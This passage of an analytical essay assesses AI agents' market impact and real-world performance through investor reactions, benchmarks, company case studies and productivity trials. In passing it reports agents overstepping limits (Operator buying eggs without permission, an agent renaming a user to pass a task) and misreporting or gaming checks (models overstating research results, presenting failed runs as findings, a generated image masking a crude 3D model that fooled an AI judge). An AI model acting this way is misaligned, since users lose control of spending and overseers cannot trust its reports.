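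Google's project, renamed Waymo, opened a driverless ride service to the public in October 2020, 15 years after Stanley's win and three years later than Brin had forecast. The service covered only part of the Phoenix metropolitan area. By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion.

Driverless technology did arrive, but most of its early investors didn't profit. Alphabet could cover years of losses at Waymo with its advertising income. Amazon gave Zoox similar protection, and Zoox began carrying the public in Las Vegas in 2025. General Motors and Ford also had plenty of other income but still gave up. Aurora survived as an independent company and put driverless lorries on Texas roads in 2025, though its shares had lost most of their value by then.

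Agents may not take as long as self-driving cars. A company can use an agent that is right 98% of the time for any work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to find, while a car that is right 98% of the time is too dangerous to drive unsupervised. Software companies can also send an improved model to every customer overnight, while Waymo has to prepare for each new city. Where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to notice, progress with agents will probably be more like progress with self-driving cars.

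### Do agent launches move prices now?

A single demonstration can move the share price of a very large company. In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot Bard with an example in which Bard made a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Ten months later, its shares rose about 5% the day after Google released the Gemini video, although Google had also published test results for the model.

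The largest stock market reaction to an agent product so far came in early 2026. On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Claude Cowork, an agent that writes documents and organises files, to legal work, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15%, and the data companies RELX and FactSet each fell more than 10%, according to Zahn (2026), in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*. Advertising companies also fell, as did SAP, by nearly 4%, according to The Star's *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reported losses of $830 billion over six days in the S&P 500's software and services index.

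Financial shares also fell on Thursday, when Anthropic released a version of Claude for financial work (Semafor, *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work*, 2026). A week later, shares in AppLovin, which sells advertising software, fell 19.7% even though its profit had beaten analysts' forecasts (Fortune, 2026).

Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path*, point out that Anthropic announced the legal tool in only four paragraphs, but investors took it so seriously because the company's coding tools had already changed software development over the previous year. They quote Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc: "While today it's legal tech, tomorrow it might be sales or marketing or finance." Investors had good evidence that agents could write code, where tests catch many mistakes, and concluded that agents would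 soon be competent at contracts and marketing, where few such tests exist. This is very close to the inference Brooks warns about.

There was hardly any evidence from customers. Salesforce and ServiceNow, two of the largest software companies, had not missed their profit forecasts or reported losing customers to AI. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush told Zahn he did not expect large companies to leave their usual suppliers because of the new tool. The market adviser Ed Yardeni thought it was too soon to know how useful the tools would be.

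An index of US software stocks fell more than 26% between late January 2026 and its low in April, but by 6 October it had reached its highest level since November 2025, according to Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. Between the end of March and October, analysts raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. Investors who sold because they feared AI disruption may still turn out to have been early rather than wrong. Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong*, expects AI laboratories to take over personal productivity software first and to erode large business systems later, one task at a time. One strategist told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when there will be more data centres to run coding agents.

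News about agents moves share prices, and investors read too much into it, but in this case their mistake made software companies too cheap. Money was moving towards the companies that make agents. The Law Gazette noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion on 12 February at a valuation of $380 billion. If agents disappoint, shares in Anthropic and its suppliers should fall, while shares in the software companies they threatened recover. Someone who owns the whole market would lose less than the headlines about AI shares suggested.

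### A story in which agents succeed too well

Three weeks after the plug-ins, a fictional memo helped to move the market. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published it on 22 February, dated it June 2028 and told readers it was "a scenario, not a prediction" (Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*).

In the memo, agents work so well that companies replace office workers with them. The workers spend less, sales fall, and companies protect their profits by buying more AI and dismissing more people. Measured output keeps rising, but much of it never reaches households as income. Citrini calls this part "ghost GDP". Agents also compare prices constantly, so businesses that depend on customers' habits, such as food delivery apps and card networks, lose their margins. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*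 that the scenario ends with 10.2% unemployment, a 38% fall in the S&P 500, and trouble in the $13 trillion mortgage market because well-paid borrowers have lost their incomes.

The next day the Dow Jones index fell 821 points. IBM fell nearly 13%, the investment firm KKR 9% and DoorDash 6.6%, according to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

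The memo was not the only news. Anthropic had just promoted its coding agent for modernising programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks' systems still use, often on IBM machines. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) connects price changes on 23 and 24 February with news of this kind. IBM's fall is therefore weak evidence of the memo's effect, while DoorDash's is stronger because Citrini had named the company.

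Economists had good answers to the scenario. Cheaper services leave households with more to spend on other things, and in the past that spending has created new kinds of work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that the trading firm blamed the alarm on ignorance of macroeconomics. But the memo had reached millions of readers within days. Even without a demonstration, it gave many investors the same belief at the same time, as Goldfarb and Kirsch say stories do.

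The belief that AI agents will replace workers may also raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that people buy them partly as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. Suppose a share pays $100 if AI takes an investor's job, which has a 10% chance, and nothing otherwise. Ignoring discounting, its expected payment is $10. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her after she lost her job, she should be willing to pay up to $20. She would pay the extra $10 because she fears losing her job, and she would no longer pay it if she became sure that agents could never do her work.

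### Companies that pretended to have AI

Some founders have raised money by describing software that did not exist, a practice called AI washing. Albert Saniger raised more than $42 million for Nate, an app that he said could complete online purchases by itself. US prosecutors charged him with fraud in April 2025, alleging that the app automated practically none of its purchases and that workers in the Philippines and Romania placed the orders by hand. In June 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, accused the founder of Joonko, a recruitment company, of raising at least $21 million with false claims about its customers, revenue and use of AI.

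The SEC's first two cases had been smaller. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system, which needed human help with the great majority of orders.

Some founders lie about using AI because it attracts investment. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found no evidence that AI mattered to the products of about 40% of them. Start-ups with the AI label also attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other software companies. The label may not have caused the whole difference, but many investors had apparently not checked whether the products depended on AI.

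These cases support the second premise for small private companies, whose investors may see little beyond a presentation. However, the sums are tiny compared with the cost of data centres. Regulators surely miss some cases, but even a hundred more frauds the size of Nate would total about $4 billion.

### What the largest investors can see

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta run the models and know how much people use them and which customers come back, so they don't need to judge agents by demonstration videos. By 2026, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet also had customers waiting to rent computing capacity.

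Outsiders can see some of this demand. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied 380 trillion tokens that customers bought through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 400 models. They counted a request as agent use if the model used an outside tool. The share of tokens from these requests rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and its customers are more technical than most. Still, they were paying for these requests, and few people would keep paying for two years just because they had seen a demonstration.

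Borri and colleagues also tested whether share prices follow AI usage. Each week they combined growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure, then ranked companies by how closely their share prices moved with it. Shares in the top fifth of companies went on to beat those in the bottom fifth by 0.60 percentage points a week. The gap was 1.7 points in the five days around the release of a leading model, and it still averaged 0.34 points a week excluding those release weeks.

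Launches therefore account for part of the rise, but much of it came in weeks without one. Publicity doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because it remained when Borri and colleagues controlled for the volume of Google searches for AI. They found no clear effect for agents in particular, as agents had been popular for too short a time. A gap of 0.60 points a week comes to about 37% a year, which is far too much to be an ordinary reward for risk and is unlikely to last.

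Investors may also wait for signs of use before they react to a launch. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but US shares did not fall sharply until a week later, when its app had reached the top of the download charts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares this with the release of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% both times. Companies were also reporting their profits in both periods, and in July chip shares were already falling and the war with Iran had intensified again, so the releases may have caused only part of the losses.

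Usage is better evidence than a demonstration, but it can also mislead. An agent that fails three times and then succeeds uses about four times as many tokens as one that succeeds immediately, and the cloud company charges for all of them. OpenAI also pays Microsoft for computing partly with investors' money, so its demand partly reflects other investors' expectations.

The hyperscalers also have a reason to build even if they doubt the technology. Alphabet's CEO, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. Suppose a company would waste $50 billion by building if agents fail, and would lose $400 billion by not building if they succeed. Building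 is the better bet if the chance of success is above 50/(50 + 400), or about 11%, so the company can be right to build even if it thinks agents will probably fail. But the $400 billion is itself an estimate, and it shrinks if every rival builds too and competition drives down profits.

Private valuations roughly show how the basis for investment has changed. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of about $29 billion. That was about 1,000 times OpenAI's 2022 revenue, which had been less than $30 million. Investors were relying largely on what ChatGPT could do, which was much better evidence than a video because anyone could test it for free. When Anthropic raised its $30 billion in February 2026, its valuation was 27 times its annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) of about $14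 billion.

At a multiple of 27, most of the value still depends on sales that haven't happened. Some investors have recently backed companies that had neither revenue nor a demonstration. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in April 2025 without showing a product. Investors can also still value a young company based on a demonstration, as they did when they raised Cognition's valuation from $350 million to $2 billion within weeks of Devin's launch.

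But the big technology companies have spent most of their AI money since the start of 2025, when the laboratories already had billions of dollars in revenue and cloud customers were short of capacity. Usage, sales and fear of rivals probably drove that spending more than demonstrations did. Sales can disappoint investors too. The December report about OpenAI's stalled sales lowered Microsoft's share price by more than 3%, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026).

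## Where agentic products have met their claims and where they have missed

Companies will keep paying for agents only if the agents do useful work. Early in 2025, the people selling agents expected them to do so soon. In January, Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The same month, Zuckerberg said Meta and other companies would probably have an AI in 2025 that could work as a mid-level engineer. In March, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

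Customers' experience was more mixed. That March, the research firm CB Insights surveyed more than 40 companies that used agents, and nearly half named reliability as a problem, as Lazzaro reported in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype* (2025). One company had received half-processed information and hallucinations. Others had trouble connecting agents to their existing software. Manus, a Chinese agent that some admirers had compared to DeepSeek, proved unreliable once ordinary users tried it.

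### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programmers got the best agents in 2025. By the end of the year, the leading models solved well over half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems that people had checked for fairness. But the benchmark's tests only show whether the code behaves correctly. Open-source maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a project, also want code that other people can read and build on.

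METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 code changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 so that this inconsistency would not count against the models.

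After this adjustment, the models' success rates were still 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally hear the objections and try again. METR also thinks better instructions could prevent many of the faults. Even so, a company can't leave an engineer unsupervised if half of the work is rejected, so Zuckerberg's forecast for 2025 looks wrong.

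Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check one particular solution, so they may reject other good ones. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes for 27 problems that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only one problem.

In June 2026 Cognition, which makes Devin, published a benchmark based on maintainers' standards. More than 20 experienced developers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Each task has blocking criteria, for faults that would make a maintainer reject the change, and lesser criteria such as style. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

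One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function. Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. This didn't change the program's output, so a test of the output would not have caught it. But if somebody later changed where the function sent its warnings, the other lines would still have gone to the old place.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from October, has harder tasks than the previous version, and their solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, an agent may have to fix a bug everywhere it occurs, even if the instructions mention only one place. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

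A score of 49.1% implies that a maintainer would merge at least 49.1% of the changes, because changes that meet every blocking criterion can still lose points for style. If those changes earned 90% of the available points on average, the share would be about 55%. That is still too low for unattended work, but the tasks are much harder than those METR used, where typical solutions changed about 17 lines.

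The harder tasks also widened the gap between models that had scored similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on the new one, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. A company that chose an agent based on the easier test could have badly underestimated the difference between them.

Cognition, which sells coding agents, has kept the tasks in its FrontierCode benchmark private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes its results hard to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives the earlier version the rating "Not enough info". Despite its commercial interest, Cognition writes in its own summary that agentic software engineering "remains far from solved", because models misjudge what users want and miss the long-term consequences of their changes. Three months earlier, its head of research, Silas Alberti, had said that Claude Fable 5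 was the first model he would trust to run overnight, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). The two statements are compatible if someone reviews the code after the model's overnight run.

### Three very different scores for office work

In the autumn of 2025, one benchmark suggested that AI was nearly as good as professionals at office work, while another suggested that it could do almost none of their work. OpenAI's GDPval, published that September, covers 44 occupations from nursing to property management. A model receives instructions and any files it needs, then produces work such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. Experts in the occupation compare this with a professional's version without knowing which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

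The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers, including animated advertisements, product designs and architectural plans. The Decoder reported that the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators decide whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

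*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), from Carnegie Mellon University, is a simulated software company with its own websites, files and chat system, where language models play the colleagues. An agent has to find the information for each task and may have to ask a colleague for it. In one run, the agent could not find the right colleague in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match.

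| Benchmark | First best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (September 2025) | 83% (March 2026) |
| TheAgentCompany | 24% (December 2024) | 30% (2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have similar standards, since an agent succeeds at both by matching a professional. The gap must therefore come mostly from the work. Language models are good at documents, and GDPval gives them all the facts. Freelance projects often require an agent to operate design or video software and to deliver several files that fit together. When Mazeika and colleagues examined the failures, they judged 45.6% to be below professional quality and 35.7% to be incomplete. (An agent could fail in both ways.)

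Even GDPval's 83% doesn't mean a model could do 83% of anybody's job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and another benchmark, and concluded that the tasks in all three are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole occupation. Before a GDPval task begins, someone has to work out what needs doing, collect the files and write the instructions.

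The Remote Labor Index has the lowest scores, but they have grown fastest. The best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the gain came from better set-ups, which now include more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that critiques the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. Success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer, so METR's time horizons, which work well for coding, can't predict which freelance projects an agent will finish. Current models can complete in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which skilled people do quickly.

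At a 15.8% success rate, most buyers would lose money. The average project costs $600, and the researchers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each. If it spent the full amount and a freelancer then redid every failure, the expected cost per project would be $150 + 0.842 × $600, or $655, even if checking were free. The agent would have to cost less than $95 per project to save anything. A buyer who knew in advance which projects the agent could do would pay $150 instead of $600 for each of those.

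The same research shows that automated grading can easily make agents look better than they are. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, but it then passed far too many projects by newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture of it made with an image generator. A judge could discover the mismatch only by opening the 3D file. Companies that plan to save money on checking by having one agent review another could have the same problem.

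Scale Labs, which developed the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, reports that its human evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. But agents fail nearly everything, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

### Where 65% is a failing mark

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. None of the results was good enough to use without corrections.

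GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who only skimmed the report would have learned something false. In another task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still produced a chart with far too much in it.

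A score of 65% can make agents look closer to replacing people than they are, because the missing 35% may contain the hardest parts. But the test can also understate progress. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers keep dropping tasks once agents can do them, the average score may hardly rise even as agents take over more of the work.

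Agents score even lower on harder work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) measured agents in fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design, law, finance and biology. The best model scored 12% at the start of November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led the ranking by the end of the month but was poor at software engineering. Buyers therefore can't assume that the best model overall is the best at a particular job.

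### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and solved customers' problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and that customers came back with the same problem 25% less often. Klarna became the standard example of AI replacing office workers.

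In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again, at first in a small trial with flexible remote work, so that customers could always reach a human. Many headlines presented this as proof that Klarna's AI assistant had failed.

But Klarna kept using the assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff, more than before the reversal, and had saved $60 million. Klarna supplied all these figures itself, and it had an interest in looking efficient because it had gone public that September. If the figures are roughly right, the agent could do most of the work, but Klarna had cut too many of the staff needed for the rest.

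Customer service suits agents in some ways. Many questions are routine, a mistake about a delivery date usually does little harm, and the agent can pass a difficult customer to a person. But success is hard to measure. Intercom charges $0.99 for each problem that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves. The company counts a problem as resolved if the customer says so or leaves without asking for more help, and some of those who leave must have given up.

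### Salesforce's Agentforce

Salesforce, which sells software for tracking customers, launched Agentforce, a product for building sales and support agents, in the autumn of 2024. The company said it planned to have a billion agents in use by the end of 2025. In December 2025 it had about 9,500 paid deals for Agentforce, so meeting the target would have required an average of more than 100,000 agents per deal.

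Agentforce's sales still grew quickly. Its annualised revenue had reached about $540 million, more than four times the figure a year earlier but only a little over 1% of Salesforce's total revenue. Salesforce also used agents to answer its own customers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 as a result.

*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a study by Salesforce's own researchers, tested agents on typical sales and service work. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks that needed a single exchange, but only about 35% of those that required follow-up questions. That December, The Information reported that Salesforce executives trusted language models less than they had a year earlier. Models started to skip instructions when given more than about eight. Vivint, a home-security company, had told its agent to send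 every customer a satisfaction survey, but the agent sometimes failed to send it.

Salesforce solved that problem with ordinary rules that trigger the survey every time. It increasingly recommends such rules for steps that must always happen and uses the language model to understand what customers write. This makes the product more dependable but less ambitious, because programmers again have to write down in advance what should happen. The makers of expert systems in the 1980s did the same for whole jobs and struggled to keep the rules up to date.

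### Agents that browse and shop

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025 and showed it booking a restaurant and ordering groceries. OpenAI's own tests gave a better idea of how well it would work. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, Operator's model succeeded 38% of the time, compared with about 72% for people.

A few weeks later Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist for *The Washington Post*, asked Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and a tip, without his permission. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask users to confirm purchases. Most people would want an agent to be right nearly every time before they gave it their credit card, and choosing eggs themselves takes only a minute or two.

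In September 2025 OpenAI let Americans buy products inside ChatGPT, starting with sellers on the marketplace Etsy. By March 2026 it had gone back to leaving payment to the shops' own websites and apps. A Walmart executive told *Wired* that shoppers had been a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's site. The software could process the payments, so this was more a failure of demand than of competence. Shops can also refuse to cooperate, as Amazon did in November 2025 when it sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site.

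Agents have improved a lot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor. OpenAI now promotes it for filling in forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. At that success rate, more than one task in four still fails, which matters more for a payment than for a draft calendar. The 40 minutes may not matter if the user is doing something else, but it is too long to wait for an agent to order groceries.

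### Research that invents and research that chooses

Leading laboratories say they are building automated AI researchers, which would be the most valuable agents if they worked. In October 2026, Epoch tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. That method, SDPO, uses a model's own earlier mistakes to train it, and the models in the main comparison had never seen the method. Their best attempt achieved 15% of SDPO's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

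GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the 15%, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results, and Owen and Bye chose the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A manager who read only the reports could have funded more work on ideas that had mostly failed. Two newer models did better but still did not fully match SDPO, which they already knew of.

However, SDPO was a hard standard to meet. Researchers usually say little about methods that fail, so a published method like SDPO is a selected success, much as a demonstration is for an agent. Most human researchers would probably also have failed to invent something as good with the same budget. Epoch would have to give people the same assignment to know whether the models are worse than a typical researcher.

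*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published the same month, did compare models with people. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 experts worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each problem. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

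The two tests used different models and assignments, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In TasteVal, somebody had already chosen a problem that experiments could solve, and the model had to spend its budget wisely. In Epoch's test, the model had to come up with a new idea and then judge honestly whether it worked. An agent with the first ability could be very useful to a research team as long as people choose the problems and check the conclusions, but it would need both abilities to replace the team.

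### How the forecasts turned out

Several forecasts about agents can be scored by now, although some leave room for argument.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Salesforce, September 2024: a billion agents by the end of 2025 | Missed by a very wide margin |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce that year and materially change companies' output | Partly right for programming, but little sign of it elsewhere in 2025 |
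| Marcus, early 2025: only unreliable demonstrations that year, and narrow uses for years afterwards | Wrong that there would be only demonstrations, mostly right about reliability, partly still open |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: an AI that works as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | Missed, though agents have come much closer since |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Missed for the industry as a whole, but Amodei said in October 2025 that it was true inside Anthropic |
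| Gartner, June 2025: companies cancel over 40% of agentic projects by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

Marcus got a lot right. He predicted that reports of brittle agents would continue all year and that users would struggle to know in advance when an agent would work. The Answer.AI team had that trouble with Devin. But coding agents were more than demonstrations in 2025. In December, Anthropic said its agent Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release.

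His forecast allowed for "narrow use cases". Programming is narrow in the sense that only about one American worker in a hundred is a software developer, but it is an enormous market because companies run on software and spend a great deal on it. So far, his forecast would have been fairly good advice about jobs but poor advice about which AI companies would find customers.

Marcus's reasoning has held up less well than his forecast. He argued that nobody could build reliable agents without solving hallucination, but coding agents became useful while models still made things up, because the agents could run the code, see that it failed and try again. Marcus left out this kind of checking when he treated scheduling as typical of what agents would do. His forecast also covers 2027 and "probably" the rest of the decade, so it could still turn out to be wrong about ordinary office work.

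The executives mostly named the right kind of work but expected agents to do it too soon. They had seen unreleased models, which may have given them a good sense of how fast the technology was improving, but they were also selling it. A forecast such as Altman's, that agents "may" join the workforce, is almost impossible to get wrong.

Gartner attributed the cancellations it forecast to rising costs, unclear business value and poor control of risks, though critics often quote the forecast as evidence that agents don't work. Gartner also complained of "agent washing", in which sellers rename chatbots and older automation as agents. Its count of about 130 real agents comes from the same release, so it is probably out of date.

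In the same press release, Gartner also predicted that by 2028 agents would make 15% of everyday work decisions on their own, up from none in 2024, and that a third of business software would include them. A wave of cancellations would be consistent with that growth, since companies often try many versions of a new technology and keep a few. Some would cancel an agent from 2025 and buy a better one in 2027.

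It will be hard to tell whether Gartner was right even when the deadline comes, because nobody has a full list of agentic projects and companies rarely announce that they have dropped one. Poor control does seem common. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Dataiku in which only 23% of British chief information officers could monitor all their agents in real time. It also describes companies that adopted many agents without deciding what problem they should solve, which better models would not fix.

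### What the successes have in common

Agents have done best at programming, where three conditions usually hold. A machine can check much of the work, most mistakes are easy to undo before the software goes into use, and the agent can read nearly everything it needs in the project's files. Shopping meets these conditions poorly. The agent can't test whether its user will like a purchase, a wrong order costs money, and the user's tastes aren't written down anywhere.

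Because programming meets all three conditions, we can't tell from its success which one matters most. Smaller differences within programming are better evidence. Coding agents did much better on tests than in reviews by maintainers, who looked at qualities that tests don't measure. This supports the idea that checkable output matters.

But Epoch's research test shows that a check is not enough. The models could measure how well each of their training methods performed and still didn't find a good one. A check helps an agent reject bad answers, but the agent still has to produce a good one.

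Tolerance of error best explains how agents have fared in customer service. Nobody can automatically check whether an agent treated a customer well, yet Klarna gave its agent most of the work because a typical mistake did little harm and people could take over. Vivint's surveys show the limit of this tolerance, since Salesforce stopped using the language model for a step that had to happen every time.

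Access to context explains part of the gap in results between GDPval, which gives the model all the facts, and TheAgentCompany, where the model has to find them. In TheAgentCompany, agents also did better at software tasks than at administrative and financial ones that most people would find easier. All the tasks took place in the same simulated company, so access alone can't account for that difference. The reason may have more to do with how much code was in the models' training data.

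Access also helps only if the agent uses it well. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts and still got the style wrong, and agents in FrontierCode can read the whole project but miss its unwritten rules. This kind of mistake is harder to describe than a hallucination. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick, a professor who tests new models for his newsletter, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, but says simple errors are no longer the reason.

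These explanations are partly hindsight, because they come from the same few cases they are meant to explain. But buyers can test them. If they are right, agents should next succeed at work such as bookkeeping, where figures have to add up and the records are already digital, well before they can run a negotiation. Companies can also change the conditions by writing down their unwritten rules, adding checks between steps and keeping agents away from payments. That takes time and money, so a company may wait years to get much out of a model that is already good enough.

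## What buyers have gained from AI so far

An agent can finish a task and still leave its buyer no better off if people spend as long checking and correcting the work as they would have spent doing it themselves. Benchmarks rarely include that time. Researchers can include it by letting people use AI on some of their normal tasks but not on others, and comparing how long the two sets of tasks take.

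### Programmers who thought they were faster

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up experienced open-source developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers listed tasks they wanted to do in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

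The developers didn't have to use AI even when it was allowed, so they must often have chosen it for tasks where it slowed them down. If an employer had asked them whether the tools were worth buying, they would have said yes.

AI was unlikely to help these developers much, because they knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and the code averaged 1.1 million lines. Only 44% had previously used Cursor, the AI code editor most of them worked with during the trial. The result is also imprecise because the trial had only 16 developers, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. In an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, developers finished a small, self-contained program 56% faster and underestimated how much Copilot had helped.

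The trial is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Cursor included an agent that could edit files and run commands, but developers could also chat with a model, mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. A participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* could not remember using agents at all in the early weeks.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered more than 800 jobs by 57 developers. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI cut the time taken by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both estimates are compatible with no effect.

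METR thinks these numbers are probably too low, because the people and jobs that AI helps most were missing. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back jobs they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the jobs for which the coin toss ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing people and jobs, using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

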